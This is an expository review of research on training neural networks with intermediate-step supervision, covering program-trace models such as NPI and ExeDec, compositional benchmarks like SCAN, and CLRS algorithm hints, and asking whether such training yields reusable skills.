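# Training models to predict intermediate steps, and whether this produces reusable skills

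## Training on steps, and what would count as a reusable skill

Step supervision trains a machine learning model on the intermediate steps of a solution as well as its final answer. For example, a model learning addition is trained on the carried digits as well as the sum, and a model learning to run programs is trained on how each line changes the variables. Many researchers expect such training to improve accuracy on familiar problems and also to teach the model small operations that it can combine in new orders to solve new problems. Work on this idea runs from neural networks that learned from program traces in 2015 to next primitive prediction, a training objective that Momennejad and Raileanu (2026) proposed in *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence*.

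### One task, two losses

In a simple example, the problem, x, consists of the string "abc" and two instructions: double each letter, then reverse the result. Doubling gives "aabbcc", and reversing that gives the answer, y, which is "ccbbaa". The sequence of steps between problem and answer is called a trace, and here it has a single entry, "aabbcc". A chain of thought is a trace that a language model writes in words or symbols before answering. A scratchpad is a trace in a fixed format that records the intermediate state of a computation.

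Training adjusts the model's parameters so as to lower a number, the loss. If the training data hold only problems and answers, the loss on one example is

−log p(y | x)

where p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. The loss is zero when that probability is one, and it grows as the probability falls. How the network arrives at the answer makes no difference to it.

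Step prediction means training the model to reproduce the next intermediate operation or result in a given solution. With steps s₁ to sₙ, the loss becomes

−Σₜ log p(sₜ | x, s₁, …, sₜ₋₁) − log p(y | x, s₁, …, sₙ)

For the string task this comes to −log p(aabbcc | x) − log p(ccbbaa | x, aabbcc). Much of the hope for reuse comes from the last term. Because the doubled string is already in the input, the example can teach reversal alone, whereas without the trace the network must work out both operations internally. But the input also includes x, so the model can reach an equally low loss by working from "abc" and both instructions and ignoring the doubled string, and we can't tell from a low loss which method it has learned.

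### Ten skills or ten thousand sequences

A primitive is an operation that a study treats as its smallest unit, such as doubling or reversing. A composed task chains two or more primitives, and each one after the first uses an earlier result. If there are ten primitives and each task chains four of them, with repeats allowed, there are 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 possible tasks but only ten skills to learn. Chaining five would raise the total to 100,000 tasks with the same ten skills. In *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*, Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give the general count as Dᵀ tasks for chains of T operations, each chosen from D.

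The hypothesis is that step supervision teaches a model the ten skills, so that it can solve most of the 10,000 tasks after training on a small share of them. The model might instead memorize sequences of steps, which look like skills as long as the test problems resemble the training problems. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) distinguish a reusable module, which works wherever its local requirements hold, from an "entangled trace template", which stays tied to the context in which the model learned it.

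The string task shows why they take the rival seriously. If doubling comes just before reversal in every training trace, then "reverse the string" and "reverse a string of doubled letters" fit the data equally well. Kong and colleagues prove a more general version. When the training set shows only some of the valid solutions to each problem, at least two accounts of how solutions arise can fit all the data, so imitation alone cannot distinguish them. They argue that reinforcement learning can, because it makes the model try variations. Under the proof, a network trained by imitation may still learn the general operation, even though the data don't force it to.

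A model can also fall between the two possibilities. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (2025) describes models that learn that two different fragments of input lead to the same result in shared contexts, and then treat the fragments as interchangeable. Such a model gets some new combinations right, but only where the training examples provide evidence that the fragments can be swapped. A few successes on new combinations are therefore weak evidence that a model has learned ten separate skills.

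### Predicting steps, rewarding steps, rewarding answers

Language models are first trained on a very large body of text, where they learn to raise the probability of each token, a word or piece of a word, given everything before it. Supervised fine-tuning does the same on a smaller set of chosen problems and solutions. In *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) write the objectives for both stages as sums of log-probabilities of the next token. Fine-tuning on solutions that include their traces is therefore step prediction, while fine-tuning on bare answers gives the answer-only loss.

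In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own solution, a checking rule or another model scores it, and training makes high-scoring solutions more likely. With an outcome reward, the score is typically 1 if the final answer passes the check and 0 if it does not. The model may write a long chain of thought before its final answer, but no one specifies what the chain should contain.

Step reward scores each step of a solution the model itself produced. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes it as a sum r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ, in which each term depends on the problem and the steps so far. The scores can come from people, a program or a process reward model, which is a second model trained to judge steps.

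Suppose a model writes "aabbc", dropping a letter, and then gives the correct answer "ccbbaa". An outcome reward gives the attempt full marks, while a step reward marks the intermediate string as wrong. Step prediction doesn't use the model's attempt, since it trains on the given solution. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) cites cases like this, where a mistake precedes a correct answer, as one reason to use step-wise rewards.

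Outcome supervision covers every signal that depends only on the final answer, whether a loss or a reward. Step supervision covers both step prediction and step reward. In the literature, "process supervision" usually means step reward, as it does in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, but *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) also counts fine-tuning on human-written traces as process-based. Step prediction and step reward need to be separated when asking about reuse, because step prediction can show a model an operation it has never performed, while step reward can only favor operations that already appear in the model's own attempts.

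### Four tests of reuse

New problems of the same kind as the training problems are in distribution, and high accuracy on them is weak evidence of reuse. A model that has learned "double, then reverse" as one indivisible routine will do as well on "xyz" as on "abc". A useful test has to be out of distribution, meaning that its problems differ from the training problems in a stated way. Four such tests recur in the literature, and the list below orders them by how strongly a pass suggests a separate, reusable skill, starting with the weakest.

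**Length generalization** means solving longer instances of a trained task by repeating the same steps more times, such as adding ten-digit numbers after training on five-digit ones. A model that succeeds can continue a procedure past the lengths in its training data, but this doesn't show that it can follow one operation with a different one, because the task may only require repeating a single operation. He, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the two abilities separately in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. They used outcome rewards to train a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on single operations on data structures such as arrays and search trees. The training brought marginal gains on chains of insertions alone, and little or no gain over the original model on chains that mixed insertions with deletions.

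A model that fails on long problems may still have the skill, because small errors accumulate. If it gets each step right 95 percent of the time, independently, it will complete four steps without error about 81 percent of the time and twenty steps about 36 percent of the time.

**Recombination** is solving a task that combines known primitives in a way that was absent from training. Lake and Baroni (2017) introduced SCAN, the benchmark whose pattern later benchmarks followed, in *Generalization without Systematicity*. In SCAN, a network translates simple commands into actions, so that "jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP. The grammar has 13 words and produces 20,910 commands. For the held-out test, Lake and Baroni kept the bare command "jump" in the training set but removed every longer command containing it. They left in all the commands built from "walk", "run" and "look". The network was trained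 on commands such as "jump", "walk" and "walk twice", then had to carry out "jump twice".

The recurrent networks of the time failed on the held-out "jump" commands. The best of them got 1.2 percent right, compared with 99.8 percent when Lake and Baroni divided the full set of commands at random. With "turn left" as the held-out command instead, accuracy was 90.3 percent. The networks had already seen the action LTURN in many contexts, because it also occurs in the output for commands such as "walk left", but they had seen JUMP only by itself. What counts as a new combination therefore depends heavily on the rest of the training set. When they put 32 composed "jump" commands back into training, accuracy on the remaining ones rose to 88.4 percent.

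Those scores are out of date. In later work by Redhardt and colleagues, cited by He and colleagues, larger models and datasets did generalize to unseen combinations, given enough coverage of the parts. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) also argued early on that very simple models could do well on SCAN without any compositional ability. SCAN contains no step supervision, since the networks saw only commands and their complete action sequences. Its lasting contribution is the method of training on parts and testing on new combinations. *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026) follows this method closely, using a library of more than 20 sequence operations that the model sees only one at a time in training and must then combine.

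A held-out chain may not be a new task, because two different chains can compute the same function. In the string task, reversing "abc" and then doubling each letter gives "ccbbaa", and so does doubling first and then reversing. A model trained on answers to "reverse, then double" can therefore pass a held-out test on "double, then reverse" without combining anything, and the 10,000 chains may amount to far fewer distinct tasks. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on chains of two to six operations. One set of operations consisted of random letter substitutions, chosen so that no two chains computed the same function. On held-out chains from this set, models trained only on final answers scored zero, while models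 that also trained on the intermediate outputs scored close to 100 percent. With ordinary string functions such as sorting and filtering, answer-only accuracy rose from near zero to 70 or 80 percent as more of the held-out chains had an equivalent in the training set.

This is good evidence that training on steps can produce recombination where training on answers alone does not. But the same step-by-step models did well only on chains close in length to those they had trained on. Pruthi and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to operations appearing in positions and next to neighbors that were rare in training. So a model can pass the recombination test and fail the length test, and the four tests do not form a ranking in which passing one implies passing all those below it.

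**Transfer** is using a skill learned in one task to perform or learn a different task. Unlike recombination, which puts the same instructions in a new order and applies them to the same sort of input, transfer changes the setting. A model might reverse any string on command, in any chain of instructions, and still not apply reversal when someone asks whether a word is a palindrome. Passing a recombination test therefore doesn't guarantee transfer, because the model also has to recognize that the old skill fits. He and colleagues tested models trained on composed tasks on problems that needed further skills, such as organizing points in several dimensions or turning a story about clinic appointments into a search tree. Accuracy improved only modestly. That result is ambiguous, since the old skills may have failed to carry over or the models may have lacked the new ones.

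**A shared internal component** that causally does the same job in different tasks is the strongest evidence of the four. A model that transfers reversal to a new task might still contain two separate mechanisms for it. Its answers would look the same either way, so researchers have to intervene inside the network to find out. Momennejad and Raileanu suggest two checks: removing the component should cause predictable failures, and inserting its activity in another context should reproduce its function there.

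Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) gave an early example in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*. They studied GPT2-Medium, an older language model, on two tasks that look quite different. In one, the model completes a sentence about Matthew and Robert in which Robert gives a ring to someone. In the other, it names the color of one of three listed objects. Merullo and colleagues replaced the activity of individual attention heads, the parts that move information between positions in a text, with activity from a different input, and recorded how the output changed. Of the 32 heads that were most important for either task, 25 (78 percent) were important for both. When they adjusted four heads so that the model processed the color task more like the name task, accuracy on colors rose from 49.6 to 93.7 percent, and later heads responded as expected from the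 name task.

Before that adjustment, though, the model was choosing among three colors and was right about half the time. A model can reuse components across tasks and still perform in a mediocre way, so passing even the strongest test does not guarantee passing the others. Overlap also may not reflect a shared skill. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reports partial reuse between two tasks that both end in yes or no, and notes that the shared part may handle the answer rather than weigh the evidence. GPT2-Medium had learned from next-token training on ordinary text, with no curated traces for either task, so shared components can form without step supervision. Finding one in a model trained on steps is therefore little evidence that the steps produced it until someone has looked for it in a matching model trained on answers alone.

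## Neural networks trained on program execution traces

The Neural Programmer-Interpreter, or NPI, is a neural network that runs a program by calling smaller programs, much as ordinary software does. Reed and de Freitas (2015), in *Neural Programmer-Interpreters*, trained it on complete records of programs running, which makes it one of the earliest cases of step prediction. They also built shared components into the network, so it is hard to tell how much of its results to attribute to training rather than to the design.

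### One core and a memory of programs

NPI acts on an outside environment, such as a grid of digits or an array of numbers. Its core is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network that takes its input one step at a time and carries a list of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. The same core runs every program, and a second list of numbers, the program embedding, identifies the current one. The embeddings are stored in a memory with one row per program, and each row has a key. To call a program, the core outputs a key and the system retrieves the row whose key matches it best, so a new program only requires a new row.

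At each step, the core takes in the visible part of the environment and the current program's embedding and arguments. It outputs the next program to call, the arguments for that call, and the probability that the current program has finished. When one program calls another, the system puts the caller's hidden state and embedding on a stack, and the called program starts with a hidden state of zeros. When the called program finishes, the system restores the caller's state from the stack and the caller continues. The lowest-level program, ACT, moves a pointer, writes a value or swaps two elements.

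The training traces list which call each program makes in each situation. For a trace of T steps, the loss is

−Σₜ [ log p(iₜ₊₁ | hₜ) + log p(aₜ₊₁ | hₜ) + log p(rₜ | hₜ) ]

where i is the next program, a its arguments, r the decision to stop or continue, and h the hidden state. There is no separate term for the final answer, which is simply whatever the environment contains at the end. The steps here are operations, whereas the step in the string example was a result, "aabbcc". This makes the loss a forerunner of next primitive prediction.

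When the model adds 96 and 125, its environment is a grid with four rows, for the two input numbers, the carried digits and the output. Each row has a pointer, and the core's only input from the grid is the four digits under the pointers. The program ADD alternates between calling ADD1, which adds one column, and LSHIFT, which moves all four pointers one place to the left.

In the ones column, the core reads 6 and 5. ADD1 writes 1 in the output row and calls CARRY, which moves the carry pointer left, writes a 1 there and moves the pointer back. LSHIFT then moves to the tens column, where the core reads 9, 2 and the carried 1. ADD1 writes 2 and calls CARRY again. In the hundreds column, the core reads 0, 1 and the carried 1, so ADD1 writes 2 and has nothing to carry. The output row now holds 221. The core only had to process one column at a time, and it didn't have to keep the carried digit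 in its own memory because the grid stored it.

### What NPI reused

Reed and de Freitas trained a single NPI on three tasks: adding numbers, sorting arrays with bubble sort, and moving a camera around a 3D model of a car until it reached a set view. The network learned all three, along with their 21 subprograms. It scored 97 percent on ten-digit addition and 100 percent on sorting five-element arrays, while separate networks trained on one task each scored 100 percent on both. The test problems were in distribution, so this result meets none of the four tests of reuse. That includes the last test, a shared internal component, even though the addition and sorting programs both call LSHIFT and one core ran every program, because the design gave the network no other core to use.

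The sorting results do show length generalization. After training on 1,216 traces of arrays with 2 to 20 elements, NPI could sort arrays of up to 60. On longer arrays, it moved its pointers across the array for the wrong number of steps. An LSTM of the same size that mapped each unsorted array directly to the sorted one failed beyond length 25. On the addition task, NPI went from 20 digits in training to 3,000 digits without an error, the longest length that Reed and de Freitas tried.

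Another comparison makes the traces look less important. Reed and de Freitas also trained an ordinary LSTM on addition problems and their answers, without traces. They aligned the two numbers and reversed their digits, so the LSTM read one column at a time and wrote each digit of the answer immediately. Trained on twice as many examples as NPI, it could add numbers of just over 2,000 digits. A version that had to read both numbers in full before answering barely generalized beyond five digits. Much of the length generalization therefore seems to come from working on one column at a time. NPI learns from its traces to move its pointers column by column, which the LSTM didn't need to learn because its input was already arranged in columns.

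The strongest evidence of reuse comes from MAX, a program that Reed and de Freitas added later. It finds the largest element of an array by calling BUBBLESORT and then RJMP, another new program, which moves the pointers to the right-hand end, where the largest element is after sorting. The researchers froze the core and all the old embeddings and trained only the two new rows of memory. NPI found the maximum every time, and its scores on the old tasks did not change.

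Using the sorting program for MAX is transfer, and since the weights were frozen, the network must be using the sorting skill it already had. The transfer is mild, though, because the traces for MAX showed the network which old program to call and when. Xiao, Liao and Yuan (2018), in *Improving the Universality and Learnability of Neural Programmer-Interpreters with Combinator Abstraction*, point out that MAX is a simple program and that nobody knows how many programs a frozen core could run. At every step the core has to choose among all the programs in memory, which gets harder as the memory grows. They also observe that addition and bubble sort share a looping pattern, which NPI has to learn separately for each. NPI can reuse a whole named program, but not a pattern that several programs share. In their alternative, the core learns only four general templates, such as a loop or a condition,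 with slots for other programs.

Nobody gave NPI a recombination test. Every program it ran, including MAX, had its own traces in training.

### Traces in which a program calls itself

In *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion*, Cai, Shin and Song (2017) kept NPI's design and loss but made the traces recursive, so that a program solves a problem by calling itself on a smaller version of it. In the original traces, ADD loops through ADD1 and LSHIFT until the digits run out. In the recursive traces, ADD handles one column and then calls itself to do the rest. The digits written and the pointer movements are the same in both.

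Recursion made the largest difference in bubble sort, where NPI was trained on 100 traces of sorting arrays with at most two elements. Without recursion, it sorted 6.7 percent of three-element arrays (2 out of 30) and no arrays of length eight. With recursion, it sorted every array in the test, up to length 90. Making only one of bubble sort's three loops recursive raised accuracy to 23 percent at length three but left it at zero at length eight.

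The two-element traces help explain the gap. A sweep across two elements takes a single comparison, so the looping traces never show a sweep continuing. In the recursive traces, the comparison program calls itself after each comparison, and the last call returns immediately because the pointer has reached the end of the array. Even a two-element array therefore provides examples of both continuing and stopping.

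Quicksort, which splits an array around one element and then sorts the two parts, showed the same pattern after training on only four traces of five-element arrays. The looping version sorted every array correctly up to length 7, but only 73.3 percent at length 11, 30 percent at length 20 and none at length 70. The recursive version made no errors at any of these lengths. Topological sort orders the points of a network so that every arrow leads forward. After training on one trace from a five-point network, the looping version solved 6.7 percent of new five-point networks and none with eight points, while the recursive version solved all of them up to 70 points.

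With more training data, the looping versions matched the recursive ones. Both versions of topological sort handled networks of up to 120 points after training on six traces, and both versions of addition worked up to 5,000 digits after training on 200. Cai and colleagues then cut the addition training to five single-digit sums. Only the recursive version could still add long numbers whose columns all came from those five sums. This is close to recombination because the columns appear in new arrangements, but the same program handles them each time. Recursion mostly helped the models generalize to longer inputs from very little data.

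Recursion also made it possible to prove that a network works on inputs of every length, which testing on sample inputs cannot show. In looping ADD, the hidden state carries over from column to column, so the state at the thousandth column depends on the 999 before it, and there is no limit to the number of histories to check. In recursive ADD, each call starts from a hidden state of zeros, deals with its column, calls ADD for the rest and stops. A call takes a fixed number of steps and involves at most two neighboring columns, so it can receive only finitely many input sequences, and all of them can be checked.

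Let V be the set of those sequences, M(i) the trained network's next output after sequence i, and P(i) the correct program's. Cai and colleagues checked that

M(i) = P(i) for every i in V

by running the network on a set of problems that between them produce every sequence in V. The rest follows by induction. The last call is correct, and if a call does its own column correctly and passes the remainder to a correct call, then it is correct too. The check took 20,181 sums for addition, 73 networks for topological sort and a single ten-element array for quicksort. It covers inputs of unlimited length, although the addition proof assumes two numbers with equally many digits.

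Cai and colleagues proved only that the network always calls the right program at the right time, provided the environment carries out the basic operations correctly. For bubble sort, they first replaced the two numbers under the pointers in the core's input with a signal indicating which is larger. In quicksort, the environment also does the comparing.

### Learning the programs without traces

Traces are laborious to produce, because someone has to know the algorithm already and write it out call by call. *Learning Compositional Neural Programs with Recursive Tree Search and Planning* (Pierrot, Ligner and colleagues, 2019) introduced AlphaNPI, a system that learns without them. It starts with a library that lists the programs to learn, a level for each one, and a test of whether it has done its job. For bubble sort, the test is whether the list is in order. A program may call only itself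 or programs at lower levels.

Reinforcement learning trains the network with a reward of 1 for passing the test and 0 otherwise. Rewards this sparse are hard to learn from, so AlphaNPI uses a search method from AlphaZero, a system that mastered Go, chess and shogi. Before each action, the search simulates many possible continuations and favors those that lead to success. Training then moves the network's choices toward those the search selected. The network learns the lowest-level programs first. The search can then use a learned program as a single action, which shortens the sequences it has to find.

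After training on lists of two to seven elements, AlphaNPI sorted all test lists of length 20, 95 percent of those of length 60, and 40 percent of those of length 100. A recursive version trained on lists of up to four elements sorted all the lists of length 100. AlphaNPI also trained on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, with two disks and then solved it with twelve, which takes at least 4,095 moves.

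These sorting results depend on search at test time as well as during training. Without search, the recursive network sorted only 10 percent of lists of length 100, whereas the network that Cai and colleagues trained on recursive traces needed no search. AlphaNPI therefore used extra computation to make up for the missing traces. Pierrot and colleagues also kept some intermediate supervision. Each subprogram in the library has its own test, which specifies what the subprogram should achieve but not how. The system therefore gets a reward for each part of the job, which is closer to step reward than to outcome supervision.

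Pierrot and colleagues also removed the hierarchy, leaving the network with only basic actions such as pointer moves and swaps. After training on lists of up to four elements, it sorted 42 percent of four-element lists and 1 percent of six-element lists, even with search. Because it failed on most lists of a length it had trained on, it needed the hierarchy to learn sorting as well as to extend it to longer lists.

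### Predicting the next result before writing code

None of these studies withheld combinations of known operations. *ExeDec* (Shi, Hong and colleagues, 2023) did so systematically, but in a different setting, where models receive a few examples of inputs and outputs and have to write a program that turns each input into its output.

ExeDec writes a program from input-output examples in steps, using two transformers. The first predicts a subgoal, the result that the next line of code should produce for each example. The second takes the inputs and the subgoal and writes a line to reach it. An ordinary interpreter runs the line, and the cycle repeats with the updated values. In one problem, the inputs are the list [5, −2, 1] and the number 2, and the output is [3, 5]. ExeDec predicted the running totals [5, 3, 4] and wrote a line that computes them. It then predicted [5, 3] and wrote a line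 that keeps the first two elements. Then it predicted [3, 5] and wrote a line that sorts them.

The test problems differed from the training problems in one of five ways. One split required longer programs than any in training. Three tested recombination: mixing two groups of operations that had appeared only separately, using the groups in the reverse of their training order, and using an operation in a longer program when it had appeared only alone in training. The fifth left some uses of an operation out of training, so the model had to infer them from similar cases.

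Shi and colleagues compared ExeDec with a transformer that writes the whole program at once and with a version of ExeDec that works line by line but predicts no subgoals. The table shows the percentage of problems solved when each system keeps its ten best candidates during the search. The held-out columns show averages over the five splits.

| Method | Strings, in distribution | Strings, held out | Lists, in distribution | Lists, held out |
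|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole program at once | 90.9 | 42.4 | 53.6 | 5.7 |
| Line by line, no subgoals | 94.9 | 80.2 | 64.7 | 18.1 |
| Line by line with subgoals (ExeDec) | 95.5 | 87.0 | 61.2 | 23.1 |

Predicting the next result improved scores on held-out problems by 6.8 points on strings and 5.0 on lists. A smaller ExeDec with about as many parameters as the single-network versions scored nearly as well, so the gain did not come from the added size of a second network. But most of the improvement did not depend on subgoals. On strings, working line by line accounts for 37.8 of the 44.6 points between the top and bottom rows.

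The whole-program transformer was also trained on the correct operations in the correct order, since a program is a list of operations. But it wasn't given the intermediate values, and it had access to all the other lines while writing each one. Shi and colleagues think this access made it more likely to learn patterns such as "this line uses the same kind of operation as the last". The version without subgoals can also learn such patterns, because its input includes the final output, which depends on all the remaining lines. In ExeDec, the code-writing model is given only the current step. On the list problem above, both other methods got the running totals right and then kept choosing operations from the same group, as in every training program.

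Some of the gain from working line by line came from search. Running each line lets a system discard failed attempts early, which helps only if it has others to try. With one candidate instead of ten, the version without subgoals solved 5.6 percent of held-out list problems, barely more than the whole-program transformer's 4.9 percent, while ExeDec solved 8.4 percent.

### How much the objective contributed

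Most of the reuse in NPI came from its architecture. The program memory and the stack let any learned program be called from anywhere, and Pierrot and colleagues kept both and still trained a system to sort long lists without traces. The traces affected how far a skill generalized. Cai and colleagues kept the architecture fixed and found that switching to recursive traces turned a model that failed into one they could prove correct. Recursive traces could have this effect only because the architecture clears the hidden state at each call.

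These early studies do not show how isolating each call from the rest of the trace affects a network when the training traces are identical. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with small transformers that evaluate nested expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1). One model received the entire trace so far. The other received only the part belonging to the current call, and only the answer from any further call it made. It used a call stack like NPI's, which *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) adapts to transformers with special call and return tokens.

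Both models were almost perfect on traces no longer than those in training. On traces one and a half to two times as long as the training limit, the model with isolated calls scored 99.6 percent, compared with 14.2 percent for the model that read everything. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to shortcuts. For example, if the result of an inner call often equals the final answer in training, a model that can see that result may learn to copy it. They prove that a model can be perfect on complete traces from the training distribution and still fail when given one of the same subproblems on its own. A model that predicts every step correctly has therefore not necessarily learned a separate skill for each step.

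However, isolation does not require callable programs. Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Differentiable Exact Learning*, trained small recurrent networks to predict the next action on a grid, with no labels for where a subprogram begins or ends. Each network sees one cell at a time and writes its intermediate results on the grid. After training on sums of numbers with at most three digits, the best networks added 5,000-digit numbers without a wrong action. Another network, with 4,335 parameters, learned to run simple programs written on the grid. It trained on 75 traces from five programs, with inputs of at most five symbols, and then ran five unseen programs on inputs of 500 symbols. It therefore recombined what it had learned as well as generalizing to longer inputs, although it only had to follow the instructions on the grid. Papazov and colleagues also extracted explicit rules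 from the trained networks and proved them correct for inputs of any length.

Papazov and colleagues present the best theoretical case for training on traces. In 1967 E. M. Gold proved that no method can identify every computable function from examples of inputs and outputs alone, even with unlimited examples. Traces remove this barrier in principle because they also record the actions taken, but they don't force a network to learn the right procedure from a finite training set. Papazov and colleagues constructed a set of rules for binary addition that reproduces every possible trace up to the training length but stops too early on longer numbers. Most of their networks didn't learn rules of this kind, though they were large enough to represent them, and it isn't known why.

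Standard transformers can also learn to run unfamiliar programs. *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer* (2026) describes a model trained to predict the next token in traces of randomly generated programs in a small language. The model then predicted every token correctly on held-out programs written by people. It has no built-in memory of programs, but it uses a technique called PENCIL that deletes finished work from the context, so here too the model doesn't have to process much of the earlier trace.

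*CWM* (2025) describes a language model with 32 billion parameters. Its training data included execution traces from more than 120 million Python functions, according to *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026). When asked what a short function returns, the model was right 88 percent of the time if it first predicted the full execution trace and 94 percent of the time if it reasoned in ordinary language. The traces were less than half as long, averaging 497 tokens compared with 1,164 for the ordinary-language reasoning.

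## Graph networks trained with and without algorithm hints

The fairest way to measure what traces add is to train the same network twice, with and without them. *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2022) made this possible for 30 algorithms from the textbook *Introduction to Algorithms*. They include algorithms for sorting, searching, matching strings and finding paths through graphs. For each one, the benchmark supplies inputs, outputs and "hints", which record the algorithm's intermediate state at every step.

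### Hints for insertion sort

CLRS represents every problem as a graph, a set of nodes connected by edges. In a sorting task, each number in the list is a node, and the output is a pointer from each number to the one before it in sorted order. The smallest number points to itself.

Insertion sort goes through a list from left to right and slots each number into place among those it has already sorted. The hints consist of the pointers, which hold the current order, and two markers. Marker j shows how far the scan has reached, and marker i shows where the latest number went. For the list [5, 2, 4, 3, 1], they are:

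| Step | Order held in the pointers | j (position) | i (position) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5, 2, 4, 3, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2, 5, 4, 3, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2, 4, 5, 3, 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5 | 1 |

In the textbook, i moves back one position at a time until it reaches the right one. The hints leave out these moves because a graph network can check all the positions at once.

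The network first encodes the input and the current hints as a list of values for each node. A component called the processor then carries out one step, in which the nodes send each other messages and update their values. Decoders turn the new values into a prediction of the next hints and, after the last step, into the output. At test time the predicted hints become part of the input to the next step. The processor is the same at every step, so it can run on graphs of any size.

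Training adds the two kinds of error together. As Ibarz, Kurin and colleagues (2022) describe it in *A Generalist Neural Algorithmic Learner*, the loss for a problem with T steps is

L = L_output + (1/T) Σₜ L_hint(t)

where L_hint(t) is the average error over all the hints at step t. Separate decoders produce the hints and the output from the same internal values, so nothing in the loss requires the output to follow from the hints.

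Veličković and colleagues call hints "fundamental" to progress on algorithmic reasoning. Every correct sorting algorithm gives the same output, so a small set of inputs and outputs may not identify insertion sort, but hints show how it differs from the others. The researchers also note that networks trained only on inputs and outputs often generalize only within the training distribution. One alternative is to train a separate network for each subroutine and assemble them by hand. Such systems have generalized perfectly, but someone has to work out which parts to use for each new task. Hints are meant as a compromise between these approaches, since a network trained on them can still be applied to a task that has none. However, Veličković and colleagues reported results only for networks that used hints, so they did not test whether hints improve on training without them.

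### Switching the hints off

The standard CLRS test measures length generalization. Networks train on graphs of 16 nodes and must then solve problems with 64. The scores below are F1 scores out of 100, which for pointers equal the percentage predicted correctly.

Mahdavi, Swersky and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks*, retrained three of the original networks with the same settings but no hints. Their average out-of-distribution scores over the 30 algorithms rose from 51.0 to 60.0, from 52.3 to 57.0, and from 44.7 to 49.5. On new problems of the training size, the same networks had scored 3 to 17 points higher with hints. If hints taught a general procedure, one would expect removing them to lower the out-of-distribution scores.

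In *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision*, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2023) repeated the comparison on 18 algorithms with a stronger network that Ibarz and colleagues developed. The table shows some scores from both studies. Those from Mahdavi and colleagues are for the first of their three networks.

| Algorithm | Mahdavi and colleagues, hints | Mahdavi and colleagues, no hints | Rodionov and Prokhorenkova, hints | Rodionov and Prokhorenkova, no hints |
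|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heapsort | 10.9 | 63.7 | 32.1 | 68.5 |
| Insertion sort | 19.8 | 38.4 | 75.3 | 77.3 |
| Strongly connected components (groups of nodes that can all reach each other) | 24.4 | 53.7 | 38.5 | 57.6 |
| Binary search | 36.8 | 7.1 | 74.6 | 93.2 |
| Bridges (edges whose removal splits the graph) | 72.7 | 30.4 | 93.8 | 95.6 |
| Bellman-Ford (shortest paths from one node) | 92.0 | 90.1 | 96.7 | 93.3 |
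| Floyd-Warshall (shortest paths between all pairs) | 26.7 | 39.5 | 46.5 | 40.8 |

The effect of hints depends on both the network and the algorithm. Hints greatly helped the weaker network on binary search and bridges, but the stronger network did better on both without them. On Floyd-Warshall, the pattern was reversed.

The averages also give a lot of weight to sorting. The benchmark's four sorting algorithms become nearly the same task without hints, and they account for 5.4 of the 9.0 points that the first network gained. The stronger network averaged 80.5 over the 18 algorithms without hints and 76.8 with them, and heapsort alone accounts for more than half of that gap.

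Rodionov and Prokhorenkova then improved the training without hints. A network that predicts hints passes its predictions back to itself, which gives it an extra stage of computation. They kept this stage without constraining what the network computed there. They also removed the numbering of the nodes wherever the answer didn't depend on it. The new version beat ordinary hint training on 14 of the 18 algorithms. For sorting, they added a loss term that trains the network to treat two lists alike if their elements are in the same relative order, and the score reached 98.7. This term doesn't prescribe any steps, but it still draws on knowledge of how sorting works.

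The case against hints is weaker for Hint-ReLIC, a method from Bevilacqua and colleagues. It uses hints to identify which parts of the input matter at each step and trains the network to ignore the rest. In bubble sort, for example, each step compares two numbers, so changing the others should not affect that step. Hint-ReLIC scored 72.2 on Floyd-Warshall and 76.8 on strongly connected components, compared with 42.2 and 66.4 for the improved network without hints. On sorting it scored between 92.7 and 95.2, a little below the 98.7 without hints. The gains on the first two tasks suggest that a network's learned steps generalize better when it also learns what each step does not depend on.

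### Why hints can hurt

One explanation is that errors accumulate. A network that predicts a slightly wrong hint uses it as input to the next step, and larger graphs usually take more steps. The original CLRS training made this worse by supplying the correct hints half the time, although the network never receives them in the test. Ibarz and colleagues stopped supplying them, and their hint-trained network scored 78.1 on insertion sort, up from 19.8 for the same kind of network in the original benchmark. They also made training more stable and changed the architecture, so not all of the gain comes from the treatment of hints. But supplying correct hints during training clearly lowered scores on the sorting algorithms, although it raised them on one string-matching algorithm. Part of the harm that Mahdavi and colleagues measured therefore came from how the benchmark fed hints to the network,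 but not all of it, since the heapsort gap remained after the change.

Hints can also force a network to work in sequence when it could work in parallel. Insertion sort places one number at a time, but in a graph network each number can receive messages from all the others at once. The network can therefore find the number that comes before each one in sorted order, which is the largest number smaller than it, in very few steps. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova decoded the network's answer after every step of insertion sort on 64 numbers. A network trained without hints had nearly all of its final pointers within the first few steps, while one trained with hints filled them in more gradually.

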